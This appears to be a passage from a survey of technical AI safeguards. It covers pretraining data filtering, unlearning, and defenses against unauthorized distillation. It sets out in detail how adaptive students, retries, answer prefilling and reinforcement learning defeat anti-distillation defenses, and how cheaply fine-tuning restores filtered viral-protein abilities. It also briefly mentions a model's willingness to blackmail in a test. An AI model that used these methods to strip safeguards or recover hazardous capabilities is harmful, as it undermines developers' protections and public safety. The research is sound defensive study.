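In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), working for Anthropic, compared six classifiers for finding harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. On these, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful did best, narrowly beating a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job.

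The ranking didn't hold on real data. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so Chen and colleagues used it to check what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data was slightly better at answering harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

The small classifier worked better alone. It cut accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's margin over random guessing, and caused no significant drop on harmless tests. This is evidence that a filter can be selective, but the model started at only 33.7%, so it had little harmful knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to later work.

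A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, which catches more hazardous text but also discards more harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that even low-quality classifiers can be highly effective with a lower threshold, given enough computation for the initial training.

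A better classifier may not help if the filter targets a behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't need precise knowledge. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a similar problem in the example answers used to fine-tune Google's Gemini. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed two unwanted traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts did not. So filtering can't replace refusal training.

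### Unlearning and distillation

Data filtering has to happen before the model is trained, and retraining is expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, for example by raising its loss or scrambling its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back quickly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, designed an experiment to find out whether better unlearning would solve this. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the first model to imitate the oracle on both languages, by minimizing

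$$\sum_v p_{\text{oracle}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. This is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and the training brought it close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

The model that had known Korean still relearned it much faster than the oracle did, even after being trained to imitate the oracle. When Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the same oracle, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Different parameters can produce the same outputs, as SpecDef's rewritten weights also show, but some make the forgotten ability much easier to relearn, and a method that uses only outputs can't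 detect the difference.

This suggests a practical remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distill the result into a fresh model. Distillation normally puts safeguards at risk, but here it helps because the student starts with no Korean and learns almost none from its teacher. With three standard unlearning methods, the fresh students relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had worked poorly.

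Training a fresh student costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student at

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha$ at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both numbers at 1 it is completely random. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged version. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

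UNDO saves more on labels, because it needed them for only 0.01% of the training data. But Korean is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology, and the relearning attacks in these experiments lasted only 500 steps. Still, Lee and colleagues found that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the weapons-related questions.

### Filtered protein models

OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (model card, quoted in Fortune, 2025). Some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

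Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested it on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's risky abilities. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the lost ability came back.

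Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organizations. They used the design of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

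Maiwald and colleagues used four filters. The widest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives from other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. The researchers then tested how well the models predicted missing amino acids, the effects of mutations on a protein, and which distant parts of a folded protein touch.

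Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, though only the larger models got significantly worse at predicting mutations and contacts. On other proteins, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones, and some did slightly better at predicting contacts. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. Mutation prediction is scored by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering of the mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. On non-viral proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

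Much of the damage was to predictions for one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models handled best. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting amino acids. They were also the only family with a clear decline in mutation prediction. The family that includes influenza showed almost no decline, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to whether a filter has removed an ability that matters for a particular pathogen.

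To see whether the losses would last, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the cost of recovery for models trained with the widest filter, assuming $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Parameters | Predicting amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
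|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under $0.20 | $0.50 or less |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | $0.50 or less |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even the recovery that used the most tokens needed less than half a percent as many as the original training. The side effects were also small. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning raised the loss on non-viral proteins less than a tenth as much as it lowered the loss on viral ones.

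Fine-tuning can also undo part of the filter's effect without using the excluded data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still scored 0.091 lower.

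These results come from one training run per model and one model family, which was already relatively weak on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also trained for fewer steps than ESM-2's developers had. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made it look more effective.

### Why text might be different

The protein filters look much less durable than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacks in the two studies differed greatly in size. *Deep Ignorance* used up to 32,768 tokens per step, while Maiwald and colleagues used 262,144 against the protein filters. The protein attack therefore used more than four times as many tokens in total, although it took half as many steps.

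The protein attacker also had all the data that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker a research collection of 24,453 documents, far less than the 8% of the training set that their filter removed. They did not test an attacker with all the removed data, so their result may be due to the attacker's limited data as much as to the model.

That difference in data could persist outside the laboratory. Viral protein sequences are available in public databases, in the form a protein model needs for training. Practical knowledge about weapons is scattered across many texts, and it takes an expert to recognize what is useful and correct. A language model must also learn to answer questions from what it reads, while a protein model is tested mainly on the task it was fine-tuned on. This last difference can't explain everything, because the protein models needed less training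 to recover mutation prediction than to recover the task they were practicing.

### Hacking skill and general ability

Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released its Inkling models with open weights in 2026, wants to know how far dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company singles out abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, which a developer might reduce by choosing the training data or by intervening afterwards. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution." In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it offers outside researchers computing credits to study whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, while barely improving offensive ones.

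Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on top, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot's published measurement shows that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training scaled up. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

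Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81% and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3.

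The most likely reason is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding code, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at that. The cuts also came late, after K3 had finished its initial training. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own count an open model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7%. The test did not measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. Because the model already solves four tasks in five, later training would be closer to recovering an existing ability than to teaching a new one.

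### What the later trainer must lack

Filtering works as a safeguard only if the later trainer can't afford to teach the model the filtered knowledge, lacks the data to do so, or can't supply the knowledge some other way. Cost is the weakest of these barriers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run of the kind used in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. A filter that makes the later trainer run more steps therefore adds little to their expense, as with the defenses in the learning-rate sweep.

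Larger models could change this. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the computation needed for recovery rose by a factor of 32 to 83. If that trend continued to a trillion parameters, recovery would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, still less than the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. This estimate is little more than a guess, partly because the evidence on scale is conflicting. In the protein models, the share of the original training tokens needed for recovery grew with size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found in language models.

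Obtaining the data is a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP documents and questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, though they don't know how good it would have to be. But whatever a filter removes from a copy of the public web is still on the web. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in restricting the data itself. Their models learned little about one viral family from the others, so keeping a family's sequences out of public databases could limit what models learn about that family. This would work best for sequences that nobody has published yet.

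The last assumption is that nobody will give the model the missing knowledge while using it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from an AI model. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

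O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little danger in such cases, since a person could run the same search. That is reasonable if the answer is in a single abstract, but less convincing if the task involves finding hundreds of papers, judging which are right and combining them into a plan. General ability helps with all of those steps, and the filter is designed to preserve it.

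## Making a model's outputs less useful for training another model

Distillation from a better model may give someone the knowledge that a filter removed. Tamper resistance in the teacher's weights doesn't prevent this, because the student has its own weights. The teacher's developer controls only the text that reaches the student, so defenses against distillation change that text or limit who gets it.

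Companies object to distillation mainly because it lets competitors copy expensive work. The safety concern is that a student model can gain the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Savani, Trockman and colleagues note in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) that distilled models often don't inherit resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A White House memorandum, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), accuses foreign companies of using distillation to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Removing safeguards this way takes less effort than that wording suggests, because answers about code contain few refusals for the student to learn from.

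### What real distillers have done

The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 targeted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot AI, which accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A distiller can therefore use a teacher model's outputs to instill restrictions the distiller chooses, without adopting the teacher's own restrictions.

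Each request looked ordinary on its own. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. It was suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. At least one reseller also mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to detect.

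In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. ThePrint reported that Anthropic linked the largest to Alibaba, which allegedly wanted to improve its Qwen models. That month three US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The accusers are competitors or a rival government, and DeepSeek has disputed similar allegations from early 2025. But the reports agree that the campaigns used many accounts and made a large number of requests, and a defense has to handle both.

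*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a company that tried to use Claude Fable 5 to make its own model better at hacking. Safeguards that stop Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions reportedly foiled the attempt. Blocking a narrow subject protects against distillation too, because another model can't be trained on answers that are never given. Providers can't block coding or mathematics, which their customers pay for. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give answers that are useful but make poor training data.

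### Antidistillation sampling

Many models write out a reasoning trace, a text of intermediate steps, before they give a final answer. Traces are especially good training material because they show how to break a problem down. Savani and colleagues try to spoil them by changing how the teacher picks each token. Normally the teacher picks token $x$ with probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x;\theta_T)\right)$$

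where $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's parameters and $p$ also depends on the text so far. The temperature $\tau$ controls how often the teacher picks unlikely tokens, which happens more at higher temperatures.

The developer would like to favor tokens that harm any student trained on them. Since the real student is unknown, the method uses a proxy student, a small model with parameters $\theta_P$ that stands in for it. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a task the developer wants to protect, such as a set of math problems. One training step on token $x$ would change the proxy's parameters to

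$$\theta_P^+ = \theta_P + \eta\,\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)$$

and its loss on the task by

$$\Delta(x) = \ell(\theta_P^+) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on this token makes the proxy worse at math. Antidistillation sampling adds it to the teacher's usual score:

$$P(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x;\theta_T) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

The first term keeps the text plausible, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. The simulated training run is a single step on one token, and the developer uses its result to choose the next token rather than to adjust the teacher.

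Suppose the teacher samples from two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, at a temperature of 1. If $\lambda\Delta$ is $-0.5$ for the more likely token and $+0.5$ for the other, the probabilities become about 60% and 40%. Doubling $\lambda$ makes them about 35% and 65%, so the teacher now usually picks the token that was originally less likely.

Calculating $\Delta$ directly would be hopelessly slow, because it would take a gradient and a pass through the whole math set for every token in the vocabulary. For a small step, however, $\Delta(x)$ is close to $\eta$ times the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ and $\nabla\log p(x;\theta_P)$. An inner product is the same in either order. The developer can therefore move the proxy along the gradient of the math loss, $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, and see how the probability of each token changes:

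$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Adding $\epsilon g$ produces a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at math. The method favors tokens to which this copy assigns a higher probability than the original proxy does. The developer makes the copy once, and each token then requires one pass through each of the two proxies.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter proxy from the Qwen family and a student of about the same size from the Llama family. In one comparison on math problems, the method left the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of the problems right. Raising the temperature, which also spoils the traces, did so only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

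In their sample traces, the text gets worse as the teacher's accuracy falls. At a setting where the teacher gets 82% of problems right, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally until the name "Stingy Betty" appears for her. At 71%, another trace repeats the word "fiber" and includes a line saying the model is there to provide XML-RPC requests, before solving the problem correctly. At 28%, much of the text is fragments in several languages.

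### Other ways to change the output

DOGe fine-tunes the teacher in advance, which avoids the delay of extra computation at every token. According to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), it trains the final layer to make the teacher's token probabilities as different as possible from a proxy student's. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that this fine-tuning lowers the teacher's performance. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced DOGe and antidistillation sampling, some of the traces contained nonsense or, with DOGe, words translated into another language.

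Another approach is to rewrite the teacher's trace after the teacher finishes it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on the MMLU-Pro exam, close to random guessing. Changing only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rewriting reduced a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

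Those figures look far better than the results of antidistillation sampling, but Allouah and colleagues examined the published GSM8K traces and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, which in most cases left hardly any reasoning for a model to learn from or a user to read. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) try to keep the trace coherent by altering only a few influential parts, and they treat the chance that a distiller notices as a drawback of the defense.

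The major providers already use a simpler method: hiding the full trace and showing a summary. Allouah and colleagues trained a small Llama model on GSM8K questions with answers from commercial models. It solved 3% of the test problems after training on only questions and answers, and 52% to 55% when the training data also included the reasoning that three of these models returned. On MATH, a harder set of problems, adding the reasoning raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Training on summaries improved the small model less than training on full traces, but still by a useful amount.

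Ngo and Chattopadhyay corrupt the style of the reasoning instead of its content. They build on a finding by Lippmann and Yang (2025) that much of what a student gains from reasoning traces comes from imitating their style. To prepare the defense, they have the teacher answer the same prompts normally and in a chosen style. They average the teacher's internal activations over each answer and subtract the normal average from the styled one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector $\hat v$. While the teacher writes, the defense changes each activation $a$ to

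$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\|a\|\,\hat v$$

which pushes the text toward the style. Multiplying by the length of $a$ keeps the push in proportion as activations grow and shrink.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay have the teacher model answer in one of four styles: thinking aloud, digressing into an unrelated problem, following a wrong path before correcting it, or using heavy jargon. A secret key and the details of the request determine the style, so the same prompt can get answers in different styles. They report that students trained on these answers consistently learned less, in several model families, while most of the teacher's answers stayed correct and it ran almost as fast as before.

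The defense alters the model's outputs only when a detector flags the user as a distiller, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the provider has such a detector. If the detector works well, honest customers never see the altered text. But resellers mix honest requests with distillation traffic, so a flagged account may also serve people who just want an answer. Those people would get digressions and false starts without knowing why.

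In fingerprinting, the provider puts a faint statistical pattern into its outputs and later tests a suspect model for traces of it. This doesn't interfere with the student's learning, but it could help prove who copied from whom after the copying has happened. Javaheri and colleagues point out that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text.

### The distillation game

Researchers had usually tested these defenses on a passive student, which gives every trace it receives the same weight. A real distiller can look at the traces first and concentrate on the good ones. Allouah and colleagues model this as a game in which the provider moves first, as the guard did with the two warehouses:

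$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is how much training on output $y$ to prompt $x$ helps the student. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, the probabilities with which it releases different outputs. The student chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the mixture it effectively trains on after giving some outputs more weight than others. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over $\pi_{\text{eff}}$.

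Both sides have limits, measured with the divergence that RLHF uses to keep a policy close to its starting point. The released outputs must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original teacher, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to remain useful to customers. The student's mixture must stay within a distance $\rho$ of the released outputs, because the student can reweight only what it has received. A passive student has $\rho = 0$.

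When the other side's choice is fixed, the best responses are

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The student gives useful outputs more weight, and the provider makes them rarer. $\eta$ increases with the student's budget, and $\lambda$ with the provider's. If $\eta v$ is 2 higher for one trace than for another, the student's weighting factor for the first is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large.

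One way to define $v$ is by how much a training step on the output would lower the student's loss on a task. Putting this definition into the provider's formula gives the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates. So the method is a best response, but to a student that doesn't react. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game also has a solution, in which the provider minimizes the average over prompts of

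$$\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

The exponential gives the few most useful outputs far more weight than the rest, because an adaptive student will look for them. None of the tested defenses solves this harder problem.

Their own defense uses a cheaper definition of usefulness, the gap between the teacher's and a proxy student's log-probabilities:

$$v(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)}$$

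The idea is that a student has most to learn where the teacher is confident and the proxy is not. With this $v$, and writing $\gamma$ for the strength, the provider's formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

This is a product of experts, which combines models by multiplying their probabilities. The defense applies it one token at a time. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the proxy gives them 30% and 70%. With $\gamma$ at 0.65, the provider picks the first token 48% of the time. In effect, customers get a blend of the strong model and a weak one. For each token, the defense needs one forward pass through the proxy and no gradients.

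### What adaptive students recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues. Their adaptive student uses each trace's gradient to estimate how useful the trace is, and gives more weight to the more useful traces in each batch. The table shows accuracy in percent and generation time relative to the undefended teacher.

| Test | Defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
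|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and a passive student's by 23, but an adaptive student's by only 5. Product of experts lowers the teacher's accuracy by about 6 points and an adaptive student's by about 7. The adaptive students' accuracies under the two defenses, 52% and 49%, are too close to rank the defenses, given how much the results varied over three runs, but product of experts clearly takes less compute to run.

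Reweighting helps with a defended teacher because the defense damages some traces more than others. Some are still clear solutions, while others repeat a single word, and the adaptive student gives little weight to most of the repetitive ones. Reweighting doesn't help with the undefended teacher, whose traces are nearly all usable. Discarding traces with long repetitions or characters from an unexpected script raised the passive student's score by only 3 to 5 points. The adaptive student still scored 13 to 16 points higher than this filtered version, without discarding any traces.

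To judge the traces, this student needs its own set of problems to measure its loss on. Such a set is easy to get for school math but harder to get for a task with no agreed answers. The student is otherwise a weak opponent, since it sends no extra requests and doesn't edit the traces. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on what a distiller could recover.

The choice of proxy also matters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy instead of the 3-billion-parameter one and the same $\lambda$, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%. Lowering $\lambda$ brought the teacher's accuracy back to 82%, and the adaptive student then reached 52% again. Product of experts stayed usable without retuning, though the teacher's accuracy fell to 78%.

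### Queries, prompts and interface

Reweighting is only one of the things a distiller can do. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies three things about the attacker:

- The query budget, $Q$, is the total number of requests the attacker can make.
- The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are expensive to write, whereas asking the same question again is cheap.
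- The interface profile, $P$, covers what the attacker can send and see. It includes, for example, whether the provider summarizes the reasoning, reveals token probabilities or lets users supply the beginning of the answer.

They treat everything the attacker does on its own computers as free, since the provider can't limit it.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling by sending one request for each of 5,231 GSM8K problems and training the student on every response. Libon and colleagues used the same problems and models but a different attacker. They focused on five settings at which the teacher still solves at least 70% of the problems.

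Their smallest change was to delete repeated passages from the traces before training. This requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defense, so it falls within the original assumptions. In the original test, the stronger settings left the student worse than before distillation, which suggested that the traces were useless. After the clean-up, the student did better than before distillation at all five settings. The gain seems larger than the one Allouah and colleagues got from discarding traces, perhaps because a damaged trace often also contains a good solution.

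More requests helped further. With an average of two requests per problem, including retries where the answer was wrong, the student almost matched one trained on undefended text at the three weaker settings. Like the adaptive student's reweighting, these retries require knowing the right answers. Two requests per problem came to only about 10,000 for the 5,231 problems, whereas Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone.

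Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the attacker's budget, $Q$, without guessing how rich the attacker is. A defense that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to retry, and an attacker can be expected to retry at least as often. If every attempt succeeds 70% of the time, a user needs an average of about 1.4 attempts per problem ($1/0.7$). The true average is higher because some problems are much harder than others. A stronger defense justifies a larger budget, and at the stronger settings this budget was enough for a near-complete recovery.

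The last change was to the interface, and it let the attacker supply the first token of the answer. Student accuracy rose by about another 5 percentage points, and with enough requests the defense had almost no effect at any of the five settings. Antidistillation sampling nudges the teacher toward harmful tokens from the start, but after one sensible word the rest of the text is much less noisy. DeepSeek lets users supply the start of an answer, while Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The defense's strength could therefore depend heavily on which company's service uses it.

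Libon and colleagues think a defense whose strength is overstated can be worse than none, because companies and regulators may rely on it and stop looking for something better. They recommend testing defenses through the interface the provider actually offers, with attack budgets based on what the attacker would otherwise have to spend, for example on training a comparable model from scratch.

### When training continues after distillation

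All of these tests measure the student as soon as distillation ends. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a company trying to build the best possible model would then continue with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In their experiments, models trained with distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than models trained with either alone.

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. The defense made the students worse right after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two weaker settings were almost as good as one trained on undefended traces, and better than a model that had received reinforcement learning without distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but they attributed this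 to the student having a very bad teacher.

They explain the recovery by the different effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation makes a model more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts, even if its accuracy on a single attempt stays low. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts before distillation and once in 50 afterward. It still fails almost every time, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds, so a student trained on poisoned traces may score low on tests and still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

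Summaries have the same weakness. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to turn summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning traces. In a test with open models, students trained on these reconstructions at first did worse than students trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the harder problems. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The reconstruction has to show the student a way to solve the problem, but it doesn't have to match the hidden reasoning.

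The students in the reinforcement-learning experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and all their tasks were in math. Javaheri and colleagues expect the same to hold for coding by AI agents, where programs can also check the result. A distiller has no such check for writing or advice, so the damage from poor training data might last longer there.

### The price for honest users

Unless a provider can tell distillers from customers, everyone gets the altered text. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling raised the share of problems the teacher got wrong from 13% to 18% and nearly tripled the time the teacher took to generate text. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial service, since customers can go to a competitor.

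Accuracy also understates the loss, because people read the reasoning to check the answer. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade traces from 1 to 5 according to whether a reader could identify and check each step. Traces from product of experts got more high grades than those from antidistillation sampling, and their grades were much closer to the undefended teacher's. On 30 traces, a human's grades differed from the model's by 0.4 points on average. On a problem about how many airplane seats will stay empty, the product-of-experts trace finds the answer in four numbered steps, while the antidistillation trace mostly repeats the question and the word "raid".

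Newer methods are designed to avoid this damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent while making it less useful as training data. This may only be possible up to a point, because a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a distiller who wants to teach a model to prove theorems. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any response with enough information to reconstruct the reasoning will probably also be good enough to train on.

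Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a cheap defense is worthwhile if it makes the distiller pay more to collect and clean data, though they don't claim it makes distillation impossible. A distiller whose account is banned knows at once and opens another, but one who gets subtly corrupted answers may keep paying for them and find out only after training a student. A careful distiller could catch the problem sooner by training a small student on an early sample. Javaheri and colleagues also found that repairing the data costs little compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

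How much a provider gains by making copying slower and more expensive depends on what it wants to protect. A company defending its lead gains something whenever copying takes a competitor more time or money. The safety gain is smaller, because a capable model without safeguards is just as dangerous if it cost twice as much to make. These defenses also don't pass the teacher's refusals on to the student.

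Making distillers send more requests may still help indirectly, because it gives the provider more traffic in which to notice them. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in defenses that look at many related requests together, though they say existing ones seem to detect campaigns mostly in hindsight. Anthropic did detect MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected millions of answers.

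## Reward models built to withstand the policy trained on them

Developers want a reward model's scores to stay useful for training a policy, whereas defenses against distillation try to make a provider's outputs less useful for training someone else's model. The scores become less reliable as the policy learns to get high ones, and any refusals that the policy learns through RLHF depend on those scores.

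### Why training finds the errors

A reward model can be right about most answers and still be a bad guide, since an answer can earn a high score either by being good or by being overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a simple case in which the score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

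$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x$$

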